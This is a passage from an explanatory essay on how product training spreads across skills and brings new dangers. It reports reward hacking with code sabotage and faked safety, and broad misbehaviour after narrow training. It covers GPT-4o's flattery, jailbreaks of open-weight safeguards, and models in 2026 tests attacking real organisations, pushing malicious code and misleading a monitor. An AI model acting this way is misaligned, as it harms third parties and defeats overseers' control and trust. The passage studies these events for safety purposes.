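The researchers checked this by comparing Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, though more attempts might have produced it. A language model sorted the answers by strategy, so these figures are approximate.

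If training mainly brings out strategies that a model already has, subjects that were common in pretraining should benefit most. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found roughly this across six fields. Training on other fields improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but hardly helped with logic puzzles, simulation or questions about tables.

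Researchers still disagree about particular pairs of skills. Hu and colleagues found that mathematics training helped coding, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that it often made coding worse but helped with puzzles. The order of training can also matter. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), models learned science better after mathematics, but science training reduced logic scores by 5% to 8% in either order. Because the results depend so much on the details, nobody can give a single figure for how much coding helps mathematics or the reverse.

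### Office work and long coding jobs

Many products now use software tools to do long jobs. In this kind of work, good working habits may carry over between tasks better than knowledge does. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars and web browsers but no software engineering. The model's success rate on similar office tasks rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. It also rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test of its work rose from 37.5% to 73.3%.

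This suggests that a model can learn to check its work in a spreadsheet and then do the same with code. But before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 attempts at office tasks by Kimi K2.6, another company's model. The researchers didn't test the two stages separately, so some of the improvement in programming may come from imitating Kimi. They also ran the training only once, and they work for Surge AI, which sells training data.

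A second study from Surge AI, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), tested transfer within programming by training Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 coding and command-line tasks. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks tested, by 5 to 20 percentage points. On one with much longer tasks than any in training, it went from finishing 1 of 20 to finishing 5. Before training, when the model failed to add a new feature, it had usually come close. On one benchmark, the typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, so learning to complete the remaining work helped a lot.

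Even within programming, some practice carries over poorly. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that training on short, self-contained programs did little to help models fix problems in large projects. Writing documentation for a large project was better preparation, presumably because a model has to find its way around the project to do it. Two tasks in the same market can therefore have less in common than one would expect. More generally, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that models carried over more of what they learned to unfamiliar settings when their training settings contained a lot of information and required complex planning. Adding irrelevant details to the training tasks also helped.

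### Training without an automatic check

If carry-over is weak, developers have to train directly for skills like giving medical advice, where no program can mark an answer right or wrong. One approach is to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A second language model judges whether the answer meets each one. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the reward is essentially a weighted average:

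r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is that criterion's weight. For a question about chest pain, the weights might be 5 for telling the patient to seek emergency care, 3 for asking about medication, and 2 for plain language. An answer that does everything except ask about medication scores 0.7. An ordinary automatic check is the special case with a single criterion, such as whether the final number is right.

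Partial credit also makes hard tasks easier to learn, since a model trained with DeepSeek's method learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same reward. If a model has a 5% chance of passing a task and makes eight attempts, all eight will get the same pass-or-fail mark 66% of the time. Giving credit for each requirement met can still distinguish a nearly finished attempt from one that achieves little. The 1,700 coding tasks from Surge AI were scored this way, except that an attempt got no reward if it broke a feature that already worked.

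Rubrics can help even when answers can be checked automatically. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers have used them to penalise faulty steps in mathematics solutions that reach the right answer. The survey also describes a system that collects criteria from the web for open-ended questions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists expert rubrics for professional reasoning and for repeating published research.

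Somebody still has to choose the criteria, and the judge can be wrong. A model may learn to mention everything in the rubric without giving good advice. Rubrics also let companies spend money to make a skill easier to train, as customers' test cases do in Wei's account of coding. A company can more easily justify paying doctors to write thousands of medical rubrics if hospitals are likely to buy the product. As rubrics improve, demand may have more influence on the order in which skills mature.

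More detailed rewards create more opportunities for reward hacking. In the office-work study, the researchers at first rewarded the model for each stage of a task. It learned to do well on the rewarded stages instead of finishing the task, so they switched to a single reward for the whole attempt.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Experiments on conduct have found that narrow training can have broad effects. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had chosen, about 20% of its answers were harmful or malicious, including some that said AI should enslave people. On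 a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o almost never answered this way.

The comparisons in this experiment are more informative than the 20% figure. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study of the same effect, notes that training on secure code didn't cause the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. Since the flaws were the same, the difference must have come from the context. Slipping a flaw into a trusting user's program is malicious, while providing an example for a security class is helpful. The model apparently learned something about what kind of assistant it was supposed to be.

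OpenAI researchers found support for this explanation later in 2025. They identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on text by morally questionable characters and became more active after harmful training. Misbehaviour became more common when they strengthened this pattern and less common when they weakened it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow training weakens the effects of earlier safety training. That may be part of the explanation, but Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained, and so had no safety training to lose.

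Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect without code. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. Even a model with half a billion parameters showed the effect. Coding is therefore not unusually dangerous as a first product. The OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

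### Reward hacking in realistic coding tasks

AI companies train models on coding tasks with imperfect graders. Anthropic tested how this could affect a model in an experiment it published in November 2025. The researchers first added documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests to a model's pretraining data. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Claude's training, choosing ones they knew a model could cheat on. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that means success, so that the tests appeared to have passed.

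At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its behaviour got worse on every test of misconduct the researchers used. In one test, they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning showed it pretending to be safe about half the time, though nobody had trained it to do this or to sabotage code.

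Ordinary safety training on chat conversations only partly fixed the problem. The model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked on coding tasks by itself. A company that tested only its chat product could easily have missed the remaining misbehavior.

Three measures worked better. Stopping the model from cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour, and so did safety training on more varied situations. The third was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated nearly every time it could, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*, and it probably works for the same reason that insecure code is harmless when presented as teaching material: if the model has permission to cheat, cheating is not evidence of bad character. Anthropic said it had started using the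 method to train Claude.

The added documents and the choice of tasks made cheating unusually likely in the experiment, so its rates don't predict how often a released model will misbehave. A separate study by Taylor and colleagues, published a few months earlier, supports the general finding. They trained GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing an answer with words a grader was looking for. The model then misbehaved in unrelated ways, including trying to avoid being shut down.

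### How much the first product matters

A rough measure of spillover between skills is the number of points a model gains in other skills for each point it gains in the skill it was trained for. The table gives this ratio for the experiments that report both gains.

| Model | Trained on | Gain in that skill | Average gain elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | 26.2 | 20.8 (science, coding, planning, health) | 0.8 |
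| Qwen3.5-122B | Office work | 17.5 | 4.3 (programming) | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 6.5 | 1.4 (coding, specialist knowledge) | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 8.2 | −1.0 (chat, following instructions) | −0.1 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | Mathematics | 3.1 | −1.8 (coding, specialist knowledge) | −0.6 |

Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so only large differences in the ratio mean much. The ratio of 0.8 also falls to about 0.4 without the planning test. The results support a spillover of up to roughly a third between related skills, and about zero or less between unrelated ones. In the earlier model of one laboratory, mathematics needed a spillover of about 0.7 to catch up with coding.

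Because these spillovers are so small, a company's choice of first product affects the range of skills it ends up with a good deal. A company that starts with coding should make some progress in mathematics and computer-based office work, but little in law, medicine or housework until it trains for them. Spillover from coding also can't easily explain why AI became so good at mathematics without customers for it. A better explanation is that laboratories trained models directly on mathematics problems.

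A company that trains for one skill first can train for others later, or it can train for several at once. The full *CARE-RL* method produced a single model that scored 62.9 in mathematics, 46.9 in chat and 38.1 in following instructions. Separate models, each trained on only one of these skills, scored 61.7, 45.1 and 38.6. Adding a skill therefore doesn't have to weaken the others much. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained in several fields with one trained only on mathematics, and the broader model did better on 16 of 30 contest problems and worse on 11. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that the broader training did any harm. When training in one skill does little for another, the main effect is that the other skill has to wait until somebody pays for its tasks and graders.

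These experiments can't rule out larger spillovers at the leading laboratories, which use bigger models and a much wider range of tasks. Amodei hopes that training on enough different tasks will teach a model to handle ones it hasn't seen, but this remains largely untested in public, since most of the experiments here trained models on a single subject.

Training on a narrow task seems to change a model's behavior in other fields much more than its skill in them. In the study by Hu and colleagues, training on mathematics did not improve answers to legal questions, but training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code changed how it answered questions on almost any subject. A company's first product may therefore have only a limited effect on its models' abilities in other fields, but a flaw in how the company grades that product could affect their behavior in every field.

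## Evaluations and incidents: dangers that arrive with products

Most of the spillovers in those training experiments were small, but finding security flaws is so close to ordinary programming that a company can hardly improve one without improving the other. Coding is therefore a good place to look for dangers that come with products.

### Claude Mythos and software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

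Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software vulnerabilities, and that the skill followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. It ran Mythos Preview and two earlier models on about 7,000 entry points in existing software and graded the results on a five-level scale, with complete control of a program as the top level. The earlier models each caused 150 to 175 crashes at the first level, about 100 at the second and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the first two levels and took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

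The model also had the highest coding scores of any model up to then, so the two skills improved together, as the spillover explanation predicts. But "not explicitly" could still mean that the ordinary coding tasks included security problems, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. Companies can also train models for security skills deliberately. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had its GLM-5.3 model practise security tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 then scored 84.5%, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, on CyberGym, a test built from known flaws.

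Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked Anthropic's claims against public evidence and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) on an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found an improvement, but described the field as "already rapidly improving", according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

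The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing for the search, and with that much effort older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers already used AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that much of the advantage in finding flaws came from fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered, both of which save reviewers' time.

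Attack may also be easier to train than defence, because a program can check in seconds whether an attack worked, but no test can show that software has no flaws left. Only one benchmark in Epoch's index is explicitly about defence, and it comes from Microsoft. But finding a flaw is the first step in fixing it, so some attack training also helps defenders.

### A head start of about five months

Anthropic gave defenders access to the model first. Its eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software had access. According to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), these defenders had found more than 10,000 flaws by late September. In October the company opened a three-level access scheme that other security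 professionals can apply to join.

The same coding skill brought both a danger and a product that reduces it, and customers pay for this kind of protection. Anthropic planned to charge participants for Mythos Preview once the free computing ran out. Its sales page, *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, says Mozilla shipped 271 extra fixes in its April release of the Firefox browser, more than 20 times its monthly average.

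The head start lasted only until somebody released a comparable *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The developer of such a model can't cut off a user who misuses it. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind this estimate.

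| Model | Date | Score on Epoch's cybersecurity index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Best as of October 2026 | 171 |

Some of these scores come from only a few tests. The estimate also counts back from October, although Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and planned to release its parameters two weeks later. Counting from then, the lag was about five months. Other estimates are similar or shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two slightly older open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. One of them was GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from a US government testing centre,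 found that it roughly matched a closed model from February.

Fasano and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this finding, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar result from the nonprofit SaferAI. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the requests involving cyberattacks or dual-use biology.

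Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai justified releasing the model by arguing that small security teams and volunteer programmers should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed laboratories shouldn't control them. Anthropic invited maintainers of open-source software to apply for access, but it chose whom to admit. A public release reaches every defender, including those no company would have thought to invite, but it also reaches attackers on the same day, and they need only one unpatched flaw.

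Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 used public Firefox fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Faster AI doesn't automatically favour defenders, because they still have to get the repaired software onto people's machines.

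### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models. In this case, products from companies that sell AI to the public helped defenders first.

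But the lead was small. Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) says there were no reports of mass attacks by then.

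*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a run of such disclosures that people had started calling "Black October". Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency security teams were strained, and reads the strain as a sign that the system is working. That seems fair for October, since people did the extra work and there was no known catastrophe. But those teams can't grow as fast as the number of flaws that AI finds, which was still rising.

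### Drug discovery and dangerous biology

A company designing a drug needs to know what a molecule will do in the body, including whether it is poisonous. Somebody who wants to hurt people could use the same knowledge. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had set their drug-design software to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them, and making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. But the experiment shows why it is hard to give drug companies good predictions of toxicity that couldn't also help someone design a poison.

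A dangerous skill of this kind could mature well before AGI. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert with bad intentions needs a model that is good at biology but can be mediocre at everything else.

Laboratories try to prepare by setting *capability thresholds*, levels of skill at which they promise extra protections. OpenAI and Anthropic each have two for biology. Roughly, a model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with limited training make a known biological or chemical weapon, and the higher one if it could help create a new kind of weapon.

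AI laboratories can't test this by letting people make weapons, so they combine indirect evidence. They give models exam questions about laboratory work, ask specialists to probe them for dangerous help, and compare what people can plan with and without AI. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes one such comparison, in which experts graded written plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold, and added protections as a precaution. Its rule didn't require proof that the model was dangerous, which is sensible when the evidence is this indirect.

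Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, according to the model's September 2026 system card. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump. Companies also write their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to its policy.

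### The trial with 153 novices

A written plan is a poor guide to what someone can do at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested bench work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks and received instruction only in safety and the use of AI.

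The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one commonly used in gene therapy, which again shows how close medical and dangerous skills can be. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

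| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (P = 0.059). Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps.

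The null result on the main measure is weak evidence of safety because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The estimate from all five tasks is more informative, and it makes a very large effect on novices unlikely.

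The result applies only to the models of mid-2025. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was released two weeks before the study ended. All of these models are now more than a year old. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised systems make fewer such errors, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case.

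Some of the difficulty would remain even with a better model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. AI is worst at physical work, and its slow progress there may be protecting people from its knowledge of biology. Robots or automated laboratories that did the bench work would remove part of that protection, but this trial didn't test them.

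Commercial interests can also encourage caution in biology. A drug company will accept identity checks to get a strong model, and it wants its own data kept secret. DeepMind's limits on AlphaFold 3 protected a business, but they also gave the company some control over who used the model. The trial ran with the models' safety filters off, so members of the public would have got less help. But these defences cover only part of the market, because anyone can download a model like GLM-5.2, which refused nothing in SaferAI's biology tests.

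### The update that flattered users

Chat assistants differ in that giving customers what they like can be dangerous. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version agreed with users far too readily. People posted examples of it praising bad business ideas and endorsing a decision to stop taking medication.

OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

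A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the clicks have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

honest: 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The honest answer gets the higher total reward as long as the weight *w* is below about 0.43. Above that, the flattering answer gets more, although the main reward is still higher for the honest one. A small change in *w* can therefore reverse the behaviour that training encourages, so a company may get little warning.

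A few of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good, and users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave those results more weight than the testers' concerns, and none of the tests that could stop a release specifically measured flattery. On 28 April, three days after finishing the release, OpenAI began restoring the old version.

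Defenders of commercial pressure can fairly point to the speed of this correction. Millions of people were using the model, the fault was obvious in ordinary conversation, and complaints reached the company within days. A laboratory with no customers might have taken much longer to notice. But customer feedback, in the form of users' clicks, had also helped cause the fault. Many people had presumably clicked thumbs-up when the model flattered them, though people objected when they saw screenshots of it flattering others.

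Later experiments support this suspicion. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again, so a company that trains its models on user satisfaction has a reason to keep the flattery.

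Many customers wanted the agreeable model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to Transformer, the model's flattery may have played a significant role in several suicides. Individual cases like these can't show how often the model caused harm, because some of its hundreds of millions of users were already in crisis before they used it.

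In a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT in 2025, 981 people used ChatGPT in different ways. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, so heavy use may not have been the cause.

Political influence is easier to measure because researchers can randomly assign people to different conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training specifically for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, but methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Assistants on sale don't necessarily have this training. To produce the same effect, a company would need to reward a model for changing people's minds, or for something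 closely related such as sales.

### Do customers pay for safe conduct?

Flattery might be a special case, since businesses have good reasons to want safe AI. A company that gives an agent access to its files doesn't want it to delete them, leak them or do more than it was told. If one supplier's agent does any of these things, the company can buy another's. On this argument, the market for agents rewards reliability, security and obedience, and wide use reveals faults while they are still small.

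The incidents of 2026 are a hard test of this argument. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth, from January 2026. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies* (2026).

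In Anthropic's cases, the models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, uploaded harmful code to a public library of Python software. The code was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it realised the target was real.

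Anthropic at first called these incidents mainly operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded instead that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in ways that let it keep going, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. The model had reasoned early on that uploading the code would be wrong if the internet were real, then talked itself out of the idea, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. When researchers reran parts of the record with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding task were much more likely to recognise a real system.

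The safeguards on Anthropic's products support the argument about customers. The models in Anthropic's tests ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in the versions customers use. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely. A separate check in Claude Code would have blocked two.

Wide use exposed these faults much less than it did GPT-4o's. They occurred in private tests, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed anything. The company didn't find the January incident until August, and its pre-release audits hadn't indicated misconduct this serious. A fault that shows up in everyone's conversations can come to light in days, but one that appears when an agent works alone for ten hours or more may go unnoticed for months.

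Customers will complain or leave if an agent deletes their files, but they may never know if it finishes their job by damaging somebody else's system. This is the same kind of gap between private and social costs that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe in automation. Businesses will probably pay for agents that are safe for them to use, but laws or contracts would have to make them pay for the safety of others.

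Customers want an agent that doesn't give up when its first approach fails, so they may even pay for a milder form of recklessness, Anthropic's term for a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. Anthropic looked for a cause and found no single one, though there is reason to suspect product training, because flawed training tasks caused wider misconduct in the reward-hacking experiments. Biased reasoning occurred during Claude's reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, as it should have if the tasks were rewarding it. Anthropic doesn't report the same check for recklessness, which customers' wishes would more plausibly encourage.

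In a second set of incidents, which involved no setup mistake, AISI gave Mythos 5 a similar task and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

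Newer models seem to behave better. When Anthropic recreated the Python incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that adding more safety tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning. If that explains the improvement, a laboratory can improve a model's conduct in much the same way it improves coding, by using tasks and graders.

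XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause. The newer models may have learned to behave better or become better at detecting tests. In Anthropic's recreation, they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A customer can't easily tell which explanation is right. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the Python incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the attack as only a simulation.

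## Forecasts of whether AI speeds up capabilities or safety research first

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own coding tools. Some people worry that these tools will speed up *capabilities research*, which makes models more able, before *safety research*, which tries to keep them under control. They argue that laboratories spend heavily on coding because it sells, and that a model that codes well can take over some AI research, since much of that research consists of writing and running code. The model will help most where a program can tell whether a change worked. A program can easily check whether a model scores higher on a test, but not whether it behaves honestly when nobody is watching.

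Any of these steps could be wrong. Coding may have improved mainly because it was tractable, writing code may not be what holds research back, and some safety research has clear feedback too.

### Wehner's forecast

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026), Jan Wehner tried to quantify the last step. He asked which areas of AI research would be the first to progress ten times as fast as they do today. He predicted the order but not the dates, and thinks the order would be much the same for any speed-up between twofold and thirtyfold.

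He gives two scenarios to show why the order matters. In one, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030, but safety research needs new concepts and doesn't get a similar boost until 2032. By then, models have changed as much in one year as they did from 2015 to 2025. In the other, AI solves important safety problems in 2030 while a lack of computing power still holds back capabilities research, so the solutions already exist when capabilities take off in 2032.

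To judge which is likelier, Wehner scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with high scores for features that make automation easier. He skimmed papers from each area, made his own estimates, and averaged them with ratings from three chatbots, giving his own more weight. An area's overall score is

(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₇f₇) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₇)

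where each f is the score on one factor and each w is that factor's weight. He gave the most weight (2.5 each) to clear feedback and to whether extra labour helps when computing power is limited. Reliance on routine engineering instead of new insight got 1.5, and short tasks got 1. The other three were companies' incentive to automate the area (0.5), the risk that a misaligned AI would sabotage the work (0.4), and available data (0.2).

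| Research area | Clear feedback | Room for extra labour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Capabilities* | | | |
| Software that lets models act as agents | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Training data | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Training after pretraining | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Pretraining methods | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| *Safety* | | | |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
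| Control of models that may be untrustworthy | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Supervising models more able than their supervisors | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Pretraining is the exception, because so much of its progress depends on computing power. Three of the safety areas score higher than pretraining.

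Feedback accounts for almost all of the gap. Without it, the averages would be 6.0 and 5.9. Companies' incentives, the closest thing to demand in the model, contribute only 0.3 of the 1.24 points. By these numbers, tractability matters much more than money, but Wehner chose the weights himself, and money can also buy better feedback.

Wehner's conclusion is fairly robust to the weight of the computing factor, which favours safety. That weight would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 for the two averages to be equal. The scores themselves are less reliable. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. He also points out that better AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time, in which case the order would hardly matter.

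One commenter argued that feedback on capabilities will get worse. Once a model does well at most tasks that take a week, researchers need a long time to find out whether a change has made it better, unless they find a faster substitute measure. METR has already run into a version of this, because its tasks became too easy for models. The commenter thought many safety questions would still be answerable with tasks lasting minutes or hours. But the argument doesn't apply to training efficiency, where researchers hold the model's ability constant, or to pretraining, where they can measure how well a model predicts text.

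### Why more code isn't the same as more progress

The best-known evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that people could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI.

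Anthropic says the eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality, and it suspects the staff's estimates are too high as well. Even eight times as much equally good code would not make research eight times faster. If a share f of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

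1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

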